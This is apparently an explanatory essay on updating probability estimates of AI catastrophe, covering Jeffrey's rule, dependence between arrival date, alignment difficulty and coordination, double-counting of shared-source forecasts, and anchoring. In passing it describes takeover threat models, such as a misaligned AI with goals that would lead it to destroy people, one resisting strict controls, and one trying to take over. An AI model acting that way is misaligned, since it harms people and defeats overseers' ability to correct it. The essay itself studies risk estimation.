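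0.7 × 31.5% + 0.3 × 17.2% = 27.2%

The forecast has raised the total by 4.3 percentage points, from 22.9%. It has also lowered the marginal probability of strong coordination from 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 40% = 32% to 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 40% = 26%. This second change happened because the person moved probability toward the dates for which they already thought strong coordination less likely, not because they changed their mind about governments.

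Someone who had written down only the 32% and used it for both dates would miss nearly a quarter of the increase. The forecast would raise their total from 22.8% to 26.1%. They could not have spotted the problem from the starting total, because it is almost the same as the table's.

### Jeffrey's rule

Multiplying the cases in this way applies a rule named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. People usually apply Bayes' rule by stating the evidence in a sentence, becoming certain of it, and working out what follows. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey objects that people often can't state their evidence. He borrows an example in which you are about to hear a recording of Shakespeare and know that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud. You give each about 50%. Once you hear the voice, you are about 90% sure that it is Gielgud, but you couldn't describe the features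 of the sound that convinced you.

The change affects your other beliefs. Say you think Olivier probably loved the actress Vivien Leigh and Gielgud probably didn't. The probability that the reader loved her now falls, although nothing in the recording was about her. Jeffrey's rule gives the new figure. If E is the proposition whose probability has changed, q is its new probability and H is anything else, then:

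new P(H) = q × P(H given E) + (1 − q) × P(H given not E)

The conditional probabilities on the right are the ones from before the update. If E is early arrival, q is 70% and H is catastrophe, the formula gives the earlier figure of 27.2%. If H is strong coordination instead, it gives the 26%.

The same change can be written as a likelihood ratio. Going from 40% to 70% raises the odds of early arrival from 2:3 to 7:3, so the forecast had the same effect as news that is 3.5 times as probable if arrival is early as if it is not. The two descriptions are equivalent for this person, but they lead to different results for someone who started at 60%. That person would go to 70% by adopting the forecaster's number, and to 84% by treating the forecast as evidence with a ratio of 3.5. Adopting the number makes sense if the forecaster already knows everything that person knows, while using the ratio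 makes sense if the forecast contains something new to that person.

### When the conditional probabilities stay the same

Jeffrey's rule is correct only if the conditional probabilities stay the same, a requirement he calls rigidity. In the recording example, hearing the voice must not change what you think about Olivier and Vivien Leigh. *Radical Probabilism and Bayesian Conditioning* (2022) notes that Jeffrey didn't think rigidity always holds. He wrote that the rule is unjustifiable when rigidity fails.

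The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) restricts the rule to experiences whose "sole immediate effect" is to change the probability of E. For a timelines forecast, this suggests checking whether the forecast, or the reasons behind it, would still be evidence about alignment, governments or the risk if you already knew for certain that the AI would arrive early. If so, at least one conditional probability also needs to change; otherwise, the rule applies.

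A forecast based only on new chip factories might pass this test. One based on the collapse of talks about limiting AI development would not, because the collapse makes strong coordination less likely even if the date is already known. If the collapse halves the chance of strong coordination at both dates, to 10% and 20%, the total probability of catastrophe is 29.3% instead of 27.2%.

In the opposite case, news changes a conditional probability but not the probability of early arrival. For example, governments might pass emergency laws that would let them act within weeks, raising the chance of strong coordination given early arrival from 20% to 40%. If the laws aren't evidence about when the AI will arrive, the probability of early arrival stays at 40% and the total probability of catastrophe falls from 22.9% to 21.5%. Philosophers call this kind of change Adams conditioning.

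Rigidity can also fail in a way that shows up only later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives an example from Jonathan Weisberg. You glance at a jelly bean, and its reddish look makes you more confident that it is red. If you then learn that the lighting is tricky, you should become less confident. But before you looked, the bean's color and the lighting were independent in your beliefs. Applying Jeffrey's rule to "red" keeps them independent, so learning about the lighting can't lower your confidence that the bean is red.

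Much the same can happen with a forecast. Suppose the 70% probability of early arrival rests entirely on a benchmark score, and we later learn that the model had seen the answers in training. The probability of early arrival should go back to 40% and the total to 22.9%. Someone who recorded only the 70% can't work this out, because a leaked benchmark had no bearing on the arrival date before the score came out. They could avoid the problem by writing down the reason next to the number, or by splitting the cases further by whether the benchmark is sound.

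Splitting the cases more finely always helps to restore rigidity, but it leaves less for the rule to work out. Jeffrey points out that with enough splitting the condition holds automatically, because every case then settles every question. At that stage every new probability has to be assigned directly, so using the rule is "simply to start over from scratch".

*Updating Probabilities* (2014) is more pessimistic about Jeffrey's rule. It finds few interesting situations in which the rule gives the right answer for people who list the possible states of the world but leave out how they came to observe what they did. The rule is more promising when every observation they might have made concerns the same question. A reader who follows one group's regular forecasts of arrival dates comes fairly close to this, but one who reacts to whatever makes the headlines does not, because the fact that a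 story about timelines made the headlines may itself be informative.

### What dependence does

The three-factor table treats arrival date and alignment difficulty as independent. The table below drops that assumption to show how much dependence can matter. It keeps the overall chance of hard alignment at 50% but lets that chance differ between early and late arrival. In each column, the same forecast then raises the probability of early arrival from 40% to 70%.

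| | Hard more likely if early | No link | Hard less likely if early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of hard, given early arrival | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Chance of hard, given late arrival | 43% | 50% | 57% |
| Total before the forecast | 23.7% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Total after the forecast | 29.8% | 27.2% | 24.6% |
| Increase, in percentage points | 6.2 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Chance of hard after the forecast | 55% | 50% | 45% |

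The starting totals are within two points of each other, and few people could say which of the three they believed. But the forecast raises the total more than twice as much in the first column as in the last.

The totals start close together because dependence between early arrival and hard alignment changes the total risk only if the two together add more risk than the sum of what each adds alone. Averaged over coordination, hard alignment adds 45 points to the risk if arrival is early and 25.6 if it is late, a difference of 19.4 points. Raising the chance that alignment is hard given early arrival from 50% to 60% raises the probability of both from 20% to 24%. The total therefore rises by 4% of 19.4 points, or about 0.8 points.

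When the forecast comes in, the link changes the probability that alignment is hard, and hard alignment is by far the largest source of risk in the table. In the first column that probability rises by five points, which accounts for the additional 1.9 points of increase. This would happen even if the two problems did not make each other worse.

A reader can therefore have a sensible total probability and still update it badly when they get new information. To find out which column describes them, they could ask themselves what they would think about alignment if they learned that the AI was coming in 2029, and what they would think if it was coming in 2045.

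### Common causes

Date and difficulty might depend on each other because something else influences both, such as the kind of AI that turns out to be dangerous. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe skeptics who argue that making language models larger won't give them the ability to plan, so AGI will need a fundamentally different design. Recent progress has weakened that view. But if the skeptics are right, dangerous AI will probably arrive later, and today's alignment methods are more likely to fail on it because researchers developed them for today's models.

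In an invented example, the current approach has a 50% chance of being enough. If it is, early arrival has a 60% chance and alignment has a 30% chance of being hard. If it isn't, the chances are 20% and 70%. Within each case, date and difficulty are independent. Overall, early arrival has a 40% chance, and the chance that alignment is hard is 50%, which falls to 40% given early arrival. The last column of the table above shows this example, with a total of 22.1%.

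Now let the probability of early arrival rise from 40% to 60%, for three different reasons:

| Reason for the change | Chance that alignment is hard | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The current approach is certainly enough | 30% | 18.3% |
| A trusted forecaster gives 60% and no reason | 47% | 23.8% |
| More computing power raises the chance of early arrival by 20 points with either approach | 50% | 25.0% |

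The date changes by the same amount each time, but one reason for the change lowers the catastrophe probability by almost four points and another raises it by almost three. Applying Jeffrey's rule to the date gives the middle row. When the first reason applies, that answer is wrong, because the news is about the approach and only indirectly about the date. Applying the rule to the approach gives the correct answer.

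The common cause could also work the other way. If AI arrives early because models have begun to improve themselves very quickly, the dangerous system may be far stronger than any system researchers have tested their methods on. Early arrival would then make hard alignment more likely, as in the first column of the dependence table. Someone who finds both stories plausible may end up near the middle column, but they should still respond differently depending on which story the news supports.

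Developers' competence is harder to place. Skilled developers may reach dangerous AI sooner and also make fewer mistakes with it, while reckless ones may reach it sooner by skipping tests. Neither skill nor recklessness changes alignment difficulty as the table defines it, so competence should be reflected in the eight risks. If news of an early date comes with evidence that the leading company has stopped testing properly, the risks given an early date should rise, but Jeffrey's rule leaves them unchanged.

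### News about coordination also changes the date

If early arrival makes strong coordination less likely, strong coordination also makes early arrival less likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this mutual reinforcement, because whenever one proposition is evidence for another, the second is also evidence for the first.

Take a piece of news that is twice as probable if coordination will be strong as if it will be weak, whatever the date. Its relative probability is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 if arrival is early, and 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 if it is late. Bayes' rule then gives:

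new P(early) = (0.4 × 1.2) / (0.4 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 1.4) = 36%

The chance of strong coordination rises from 32% to 48%, and the total falls from 22.9% to 20.0%. Without the backward step of updating the date, the total would be 20.5%, half a percentage point higher.

Whether to take that step depends on why the arrival date and coordination are linked. If strong coordination delays AI, a new agreement to restrict training is a good reason to expect AI later. But the link may exist only because governments need years to organize. In that case, an agreement signed today shows that governments are willing to coordinate but gives no reason to expect AI later, so the probability for the arrival date should stay at 40% and 20.5% is the right answer.

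In that second case, it is wrong to assume that the news is equally probable at both dates once we know how strong coordination will be. If governments manage strong coordination by an early date, they must have been unusually willing, so an agreement today is more probable than if they had managed it later. If they fail by an early date, they may just have run out of time, so an agreement today is again more probable than if they had failed with more time. These differences cancel the backward step.

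With backward updating, the order in which people process news can affect their result if they copy in published probabilities. After the coordination news has lowered the probability of early arrival to 36%, a timelines forecast with a likelihood ratio of 3.5 raises it to 67%, and taking the two in the opposite order gives the same result. Someone who instead sets the probability to the forecaster's 70% ends with 70% if the forecast comes last and 67% if it comes first. The difference is small here, but a person who regularly copies in published numbers discards whatever they had inferred about the date from other news.

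### Difficulty and coordination

The three-factor table assumes that strong coordination is equally likely whether alignment is hard or easy. But there are good reasons to think it is more likely when alignment is hard, and also good reasons to think it is less likely.

If alignment is hard, warning incidents are more likely, and they may lead governments to act. Cappelen and colleagues think that people who want a ban on more powerful AI should be ready to use such incidents to get one. But they also list three obstacles to a ban that incidents might not remove. People would struggle to agree that AI threatens humanity's survival, many would gain from continuing to build it, and each developer would be in a race that it couldn't safely quit on its own.

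The first obstacle is most serious when the danger is hard to see. When a model misbehaves openly, everyone sees the same evidence. But if a model passes every test and only some experts distrust it, governments can reasonably disagree about whether there is a problem, and the companies that want to continue will have experts on their side. So whether hard alignment helps or hurts coordination may depend mostly on whether alignment failures are visible.

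In the next table, hard and easy alignment change the chance of strong coordination by ten percentage points in opposite directions, so the overall chance is still 32%. The news is again twice as probable if coordination will be strong as if it won't.

| | Danger prompts agreement | No link | Dispute blocks agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of strong coordination if early: hard / easy | 30% / 10% | 20% / 20% | 10% / 30% |
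| Chance of strong coordination if late: hard / easy | 50% / 30% | 40% / 40% | 30% / 50% |
| Total before the news | 21.8% | 22.9% | 24.1% |
| Total after the news | 19.8% | 20.0% | 20.2% |
| Chance of hard after the news | 54% | 50% | 46% |

The good news lowers the total by about two points in the first column and four in the last. In the first column, agreement is also a sign of danger, as in the earlier example of American regulations, and this cancels part of the benefit. If disputes about the danger keep the parties from agreeing, agreement suggests that there was less to dispute. The three totals are almost the same after the news, so people who disagreed about this link would disagree less about the risk than before.

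Coordination might also affect alignment. Cappelen and colleagues argue that the goals of powerful AI systems are likely to conflict with ours, partly because people plan to control them. Strict joint controls could give an AI more reason to resist, but would make it harder to succeed. Governments that share safety research would make alignment failures less likely. Like developers' competence, these effects belong in the table's risks, not in its probability that alignment is hard.

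### When one factor makes another irrelevant

Some links between factors disappear once we know a third thing. In the example about the current approach to AI, we learn something about difficulty from the date only because the date is evidence about which approach was enough. Someone who already knows which approach was enough learns nothing more from the date about whether alignment is hard. Statisticians say that the approach "screens off" the date from difficulty. Rigidity is an example of this, since it requires E to screen off the news from everything else.

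A factor can also stop mattering to the risk. If the table's early risks also applied to late arrival, the date would affect the total only by changing the odds of strong coordination. The forecast that raised early arrival to 70% would then add about one point instead of 4.3. In that case, someone who already knew how strong coordination would be could ignore the forecast. Likewise, if governments enforced a complete and permanent ban on dangerous AI, the difficulty of aligning such AI would no longer affect the risk.

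Learning an outcome can do the opposite and link factors that were independent. With the table's numbers, someone in 2101 who knows that AI arrived early and no catastrophe followed would lower the chance that alignment was hard from 50% to 34%. Learning that coordination was strong would raise it back to 42%, because good coordination helps to explain the survival. Learning instead that coordination was weak would lower it to 31%. Similarly, if a developer releases a model today and no incident follows, that is stronger evidence that the model is safe if nobody was restricting what it could do.

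### When it is safe to treat factors as independent

Ignoring dependence does little harm when the update is small. In the dependence table, treating date and difficulty as independent gave an increase in catastrophe probability that was off by 1.9 points when the probability of early arrival rose by 30 points. For a rise of five points, the error would be about 0.3 points, much less than most people's uncertainty about any of the eight risks. Ignoring dependence also does little harm if someone wants only a rough total from a table like this one, in which every case has its own risk.

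It does far more harm in a long product. Cappelen and colleagues describe four layers of protection, any one of which would be enough for humanity to survive:

- scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful
- a worldwide ban stops it
- powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy us
- people reliably detect and disable any AI whose goals would

If each of four layers has a 50% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is about 6%. If the first layer has a 50% chance of failing, but each failure raises the next layer's chance of failing to 80%, the chance that all four fail is 0.5 × 0.8³, or about 26%. These figures are invented, but it is easy to produce a fourfold difference with inputs that don't look extreme.

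Like Carlsmith, Cappelen and colleagues use conditional probabilities, estimating each layer's probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. They compare this to being stranded on an island that two boat companies might serve. The estimate for the second company should be the chance that it sends a boat given that the first doesn't. If a storm is keeping the first boat in port, it may stop the second too, so that chance may be much lower than the second company's usual record suggests.

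Modelers in other fields make the same mistake. Jackson and colleagues write that some simpler models of cybersecurity risk treat their variables as independent or only weakly related. Such models can miss that the later stages of an attack depend on the success of the earlier ones.

For someone with a small table, a reasonable compromise is to record a link if they can explain it and news about either factor comes often. The link between date and coordination meets both conditions. The link between difficulty and coordination is harder because people can explain it in either direction, so it is better to calculate the total both ways than to assume that the two explanations cancel.

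## Counting the same evidence twice

Someone might use the three-factor table to update on a timelines forecast, get a catastrophe probability of 27.2%, and then halve the chance of strong coordination at each date because governments will have less time to organize. This raises the total to 29.3%. But the table already accounts for the lost time, so the extra 2.1 percentage points come from counting the forecast twice.

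Double counting moves the estimate further than the evidence justifies. It exaggerates good news as much as bad, so it can make people too optimistic or too pessimistic.

### Adding a consequence that the table already includes

The table gives strong coordination a 20% chance if arrival is early and 40% if it is late, so the forecast alone had already lowered its overall chance to 26%. Halving both figures lowers it again, to 13%. The reason given for the halving doesn't apply to late arrival, because governments would have as much time as before.

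Unlike a collapse of talks between governments, which would justify the same halving, "there is less time" only restates the change in the date.

There is a partial exception, because "early" covers several years. A forecast that moves arrival from 2030 to 2027 stays within the early period but gives governments three fewer years, and the person may have chosen the 20% with 2030 in mind. Lowering the 20% to 10% and leaving the late figure at 40% gives a total of 28.4%.

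This mistake is just as easy to make with the eight risks. Raising the four early risks by a fifth because researchers have less time would increase the total from 27.2% to 31.6%, but lost research time is already one reason the early risks are higher than the late ones.

Brendan Halstead addressed a similar point in the AI Futures Project's August 2026 timelines update. Halstead suspected that models' poor reasoning and imperfect alignment might slow the automation of coding. But these problems were already limiting how much AI helped programmers, so a forecast that extrapolated the measured speedup included their effect. They would justify a later date only if reasoning and alignment improved more slowly than the models' technical skills.

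### Forecasts that share a source

The forecast in the table had a likelihood ratio of 3.5 in favor of early arrival. Suppose a second forecaster reaches the same conclusion a week later. Applying the ratio again raises the probability of early arrival from 70% to 89% and the total to 29.9%. That is correct if the two forecasters worked from separate evidence. If both relied only on the same benchmark chart, the second forecast was predictable from the first and should not change either probability.

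The general rule covers both cases and everything between them:

ratio for both forecasts = ratio for the first × ratio for the second, given the first

| What the second forecaster adds | Ratio for the second, given the first | Early arrival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because both used the same chart | 1 | 70% | 27.2% |
| Some evidence of their own | 1.5 | 78% | 28.3% |
| Equally strong, separate evidence | 3.5 | 89% | 29.9% |

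Always treating forecasts as separate can make the estimate 2.7 points too high here, and always treating them as copies can make it 2.7 points too low. Averaging doesn't solve the problem. If two forecasters both started at 40% and reached 70% from separate evidence, their combined evidence supports 89%, but the average is still 70%.

So a reader needs to know what each forecaster relied on. In 2026 an obvious candidate for a shared source was METR's measurement of "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that an AI can complete at a given success rate.

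### How far two 2026 forecasts rest on METR

The AI Futures Project's earlier model used only the time-horizon trend to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive, although the forecasters weren't sure what time horizon such an AI would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. In August they added two more methods. They gave the most weight to one based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The other extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue as models improve.

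A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

METR contributed to this method too, but with different data. Its study of software developers found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought these figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo used 1.04 as a rough lower bound. He also used an average of 4 from a survey of Anthropic's staff and Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for AI research work as a whole.

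All three methods gave similar dates, but they were only partly independent. Kokotajlo was struck that they had agreed "independently", though the same people chose the inputs for all three and ran them through the same model of AI progress. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, though they had tried not to look at the results first. Eli Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his inputs for that method. Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time also came partly from Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly than the staff surveys implied. Treating these three people's estimates as separate evidence would therefore count some of the same judgments more than once.

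Kokotajlo responded to the agreement by becoming slightly more confident, which seems about right. He also moved his date a month earlier because events were unfolding at about 75% of the speed in the *AI 2027* scenario, a pace that would put an Automated Coder in mid-2027. That comparison also overlaps with the others, since uplift is one of the things it tracks.

The overlap is harder to judge for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Wave 8, published in June, asked about METR's benchmark in separate questions. The median expert gave even odds that AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, while the superforecasters' median date was 2028. Panelists also forecast when AGI would arrive. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Assuming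 AGI arrives before 2100, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

The institute's summary doesn't say that anyone derived these AGI dates from METR's results. Panelists saw the benchmark in the same survey, so it may have influenced them, but nobody has measured by how much. Despite any shared evidence, the two groups reached different views. The August medians for an Automated Coder ran from late 2027 to early 2030, about twenty years before the panel's date for AGI. The milestones differ, but people who expected automated coding to lead quickly to AGI would put the two dates closer together.

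Forecasters can even disagree about whether the same trend should raise or lower their estimates. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the author saw a reasonable case for raising the chance that AI research would be fully automated by 2033, because METR's results had made the time-horizon trend look more reliable. But the author thought the lack of unusually fast progress that year outweighed this.

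Someone who has already updated on METR's task lengths should therefore still give the August forecast some weight, because it also uses staff surveys and revenue figures. They should give it much less if they have also updated on the group's previous forecast, from April, because the August dates are only slightly earlier. The group's November update relied more heavily on METR, through an estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress, so anyone who has already counted that estimate separately should update less on it.

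### Experiments on correlation neglect

Psychologists and economists call the failure to allow for shared sources "correlation neglect". Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested for it in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*. They asked people, mostly students at the University of Bonn, to estimate a hidden number. Four equally accurate computers each produced a reading, with independent errors. One group saw all four readings. The other saw computer A's reading and the average of A's reading with each of the other three. The second group could work out all four readings from this, so the two groups should have given the same answers.

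In one round the readings were 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the best estimate was their average, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, where the last three numbers are the averages of 12 with each of the other readings. Someone who simply averages these four numbers gets 9.88, because A's reading of 12 then has 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%. To correct for this, they would have to double each of the three averages and subtract 12, which recovers the 9, 10 and 0.

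The main comparison involved 188 people, who each completed ten rounds and earned more for accurate answers. Before starting, they had to pass a quiz on how the computers worked. In nine of the ten rounds, the groups' answers differed significantly in the direction expected from double counting. On a scale where 0 means fully correcting for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it, the group with overlapping information scored 0.38 higher on average. Most people in that group scored close to 0 or 1. Tripling the payments made people take longer to answer but did not make their answers more accurate.

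People struggled more with noticing the problem than with the arithmetic. When Enke and Zimmermann reduced the setup to two computers and one average, the bias disappeared. It came back when they added redundant messages, which raised the score by 0.34 although the calculation was no harder. In another version, people faced both kinds of information in different rounds and had to pay attention to which kind they were getting, which lowered the score by 0.25 compared with the original setup. Anyone comparing AI forecasts might likewise gain more from listing which sources each forecaster relied on than from calculating more carefully.

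The effect also appeared with real news. Enke and Zimmermann asked 151 people to predict Germany's economic growth in 2012. Some read an article about a joint forecast of 0.9% by several research institutes. Others also read about an earlier forecast of 1.3% by one of those institutes. The joint forecast already included that institute's view. The median prediction was 0.82% in the first group and 1.10% in the second.

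Trading didn't solve the problem either. In another experiment, groups of eight traded assets whose value they had to estimate from the same kinds of information. Overlapping information distorted the prices, and the distortion didn't shrink over ten rounds, even though traders learned the true value after each one. These experiments used students and small sums, but the participants knew exactly how their sources overlapped. Readers of AI forecasts rarely do, so they may well find it harder to correct for the overlap.

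Someone who notices an overlap can also overcorrect. In the round with readings of 12, 9, 10 and 0, a person might discard the three averages because of the overlap and keep only A's reading. Their answer would be 12, which is twice as far from the best estimate as the 9.88 from double counting. Dismissing the August timelines update as a repeat of METR's data would be a similar mistake.

The true number in that round was 10, so double counting happened to give the most accurate answer. Lucky results like this are one reason Enke and Zimmermann doubt that people would quickly learn from feedback.

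### Treating expected news as a surprise

Someone can also count evidence twice by allowing for it in advance and then reacting to it in full when it arrives. Suppose the person who gives early arrival a 40% chance is 80% sure that the next major model will pass a difficult coding test. They will raise their estimate for early arrival to 45% if it passes and lower it to 20% if it fails. These figures are consistent, because 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 20% = 40%.

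The principle, called conservation of expected evidence, is the averaging rule applied to one's own future beliefs. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that a high chance of weak evidence in one direction has to balance a low chance of strong evidence in the other.

When the model passes, the total should rise from 22.9% to 23.6%. A failure would have lowered it to 20.1%. But the news coverage is dramatic, and the person raises early arrival to 70% and the total to 27.2%. Their own expectations rule this out. If H is early arrival and E is the model passing the test, the averaging rule sets a ceiling:

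new P(H) ≤ old P(H) / P(E)

With these numbers, the probability of early arrival could rise to at most 40% / 0.8 = 50%, and only if a failed test would have ruled out early arrival completely. The total could then have risen to at most 24.4%. A jump to 70% is consistent with the original 40% only if the person thought the model had at most a 57% chance of passing.

Carlsmith thinks people make this mistake because they don't take distant events seriously until they see them up close. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, he describes reading a 2023 paper in which 25 AI agents lived together in a simulated world and organized a Valentine's Day party. He felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation, even though a year earlier he would have thought it very likely that he would see something like this.

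The same ceiling limits how much anyone can expect their estimate to grow. Carlsmith points out that you should never see more than a 50% chance that your probability will later double, or more than a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold. Someone might put the risk of an AI catastrophe below one in a thousand because no leading scientific journal has endorsed the argument for it. If they think there is a 10% chance that one will, and would then raise their estimate above 1%, that possibility alone should put their current estimate above one in a thousand. The limit also applies to people who are almost certain of catastrophe. Someone at 99.99% should see less than a 1% chance that they will ever fall to 99%.

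Expected news can rightly change an estimate if you were less than certain of it, as with the 0.7 points for the coding test. Carlsmith gives the example of being 99% sure that Donald Trump has won an election and opening a newspaper to check. You are also 99% sure that your probability is about to rise to 100%, and it should rise when you read that he won. You can't raise it in advance, because there is a 1% chance that it will fall to zero instead.

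Forecasters can be surprised by when a result arrives even if they expected the result itself. When wave 8 of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel opened on April 20, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. A panelist who had expected roughly that figure by December could reasonably treat its arrival in May as evidence of faster progress, but should not update as if they had never expected AI to manage three-hour tasks.

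Estimates that keep swinging back and forth are another warning sign. A commenter on *Predictable updating about AI risk* calculated that a rise from 20% to 30% should have at most a two-thirds chance of happening, and a fall from 30% to 20% at most a seven-eighths chance. Ten such rises, each followed by such a fall, should have less than a 0.5% chance. Carlsmith says his worry varies from day to day, and he passes on Katja Grace's suggestion that this may be because people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once. If so, they could steady their estimates by writing down each piece of evidence, its source and how likely it had seemed beforehand.

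## Comparing the computed total with the earlier one

Carrying the timelines forecast through the three-factor table raises the total from 22.9% to 27.2%. Someone who has been quoting the old figure for a year may feel that the new one is too high. They might keep the old one, or they might review the inputs, decide that 50% was always slightly too pessimistic for alignment, and stop adjusting once the total is back near 23%. Both are anchoring, which means keeping an estimate too close to its starting value.

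### Solving for the hidden adjustment

We can calculate what a person would have to believe to keep the old total. If every other input stays fixed, the total depends on h, the probability that alignment is hard, in a straight line:

total = risk if easy + h × (risk if hard − risk if easy)

With early arrival at 70%, the risk is 46.8% if alignment is hard and 7.6% if it is easy. Setting the total to 22.9% gives:

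h = (22.9 − 7.6) / (46.8 − 7.6) = 39%

So keeping the old total means cutting the probability of hard alignment from 50% to 39%. That cut would be right if the person had received evidence that was about 1.6 times as probable if alignment is easy as if it is hard, but they have received no evidence about alignment. Even someone who compromises and reports a total of 25% has cut the probability of hard alignment to 44%.

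The same method works for the other inputs. Any one of these changes would bring the total back to 22.9%:

| Input | Before | Needed to keep 22.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that alignment is hard | 50% | 39% |
| Chance of strong coordination, early / late | 20% / 40% | 46% / 66% |
| Risks in the four early cases | As in the table | About a fifth lower |
| All eight risks | As in the table | 16% lower |

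Most of these look suspicious when written down, but several small changes are harder to notice. Lowering the chance of hard alignment to 46%, adding eight points to the chance of strong coordination at each date and cutting every risk by 6% also gives 22.9%, and few people would question any of the three. A good safeguard is to save the old inputs, compare them with the new ones and justify every difference with a piece of news.

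Anchoring can also keep an estimate too high. If a laboratory result halves the odds that alignment is hard, the total from the original table falls to 17.4%. Someone who still reports 22.9% would have to raise the probability of early arrival from 40% to 90% to justify that figure.

### Experiments on anchoring

In the classic demonstration of anchoring, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up. Then they asked people to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

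People can also anchor on their own unfinished calculations. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little. A forecaster who calculates the effect of one factor and guesses the rest could make a similar mistake.

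Later research supports the general effect but suggests that the wheel of fortune experiment is a poor guide to its size. Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, pooled 2,601 results and found an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, which remained large after they allowed for extensive publication bias. But the effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number. Incentives also seemed to weaken it, contrary to the 1974 result on payment, as did attempts to correct the bias.

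*Conducting Online Behavioral Research Using Crowdsourcing Services in Japan* used people's phone numbers as anchors in a Japanese version of the African countries question. It found a weak effect among students and no significant effect among online workers, though some participants may have looked up the answer. Anchors that look like information have had clearer effects. *Ok Google* reports that Many Labs 1, a large replication project, confirmed an experiment in which people estimated quantities such as daily births in the United States after seeing a figure that was far too high or too low. For prices, *Anchoring in economics* combined 53 studies and found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had suggested.

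A forecaster's old total is more like an informative anchor than a random number, so the weak effects found with random numbers give little reassurance that it won't bias the new estimate. Unlike either kind of anchor, the old total summarizes real evidence, so staying close to it is correct when the new evidence is weak. It is an error only when the estimate moves less than the new evidence justifies.

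Alongside its 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the probability of human extinction by 2100. When they answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. In the discussion under the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a staff member said that the size of the difference was surprising and that the difference was probably smaller for experts. The examples may have acted as anchors, but the answer format changed too, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

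### Judging several events together

People also misjudge combinations of events, which can skew an intuitive total when it is compared with a computed one. In a 1973 study by Maya Bar-Hillel, described by Tversky and Kahneman, most people preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90% red (a 48% chance) rather than on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red (50%). People also preferred the single draw to getting at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red (52%).

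The differences are tiny, but people chose the less likely event both times. Tversky and Kahneman explain this as anchoring on the probability of a single draw, 90% or 10%. If the same thing happens with AI, people will overestimate the probability of a catastrophe that needs a long chain of premises and underestimate the probability of one that could come about in many different ways. Since an AI catastrophe fits both descriptions, we can't tell from the experiment whether an intuitive total is likely to be too high or too low.

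Practice doesn't seem to stop people from overestimating the probability that several events will all happen. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) gave people more experience with the separate events. Their estimates for the combinations then tracked the true probabilities better but were still too high. Memory aids showing the separate probabilities did reduce the overestimation, which is one reason to write the factors down.

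The order of the questions also matters. For *The Probabilities of Unique Events* (2012), 39 people estimated the probabilities of two one-off events and of both happening. In 56% of trials, their three answers could not all be correct. The figure was 62% when they judged the combination first and 51% when they judged it last. Someone who writes down an overall catastrophe probability before estimating the factors should therefore expect it to differ from the computed total. But an overall probability chosen afterward may match the total only because the person has just seen the factors.

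### How 3.38% became 17.42%

A person's published total can also change a lot when their factors have barely changed. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), Liam Robins explains why his estimate rose from 3.38% in a little over a year. He uses podcaster Liron Shapira's list of eleven claims, each of which, if true, would be a reason to expect no catastrophe. Robins ends up with nine probabilities because he merges two of the claims and gives no number to another, that worrying about AI doom is bad reasoning.

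Robins's calculation gives a total of 42.2%, compared with 37.5% using his 2025 probabilities. The 42.2% is the sum of two branches. In the first, a misaligned AI tries to take over, nobody stops it and it doesn't spare us, which contributes 32.9 percentage points. In the second, AI far beyond human intelligence arrives without becoming such a threat, but the future goes badly anyway, which adds 9.3 points. Multiplying together the chances that each of the nine claims is false would have given 6.6%.

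Only three of the nine had changed. The last column applies the changes one after another.

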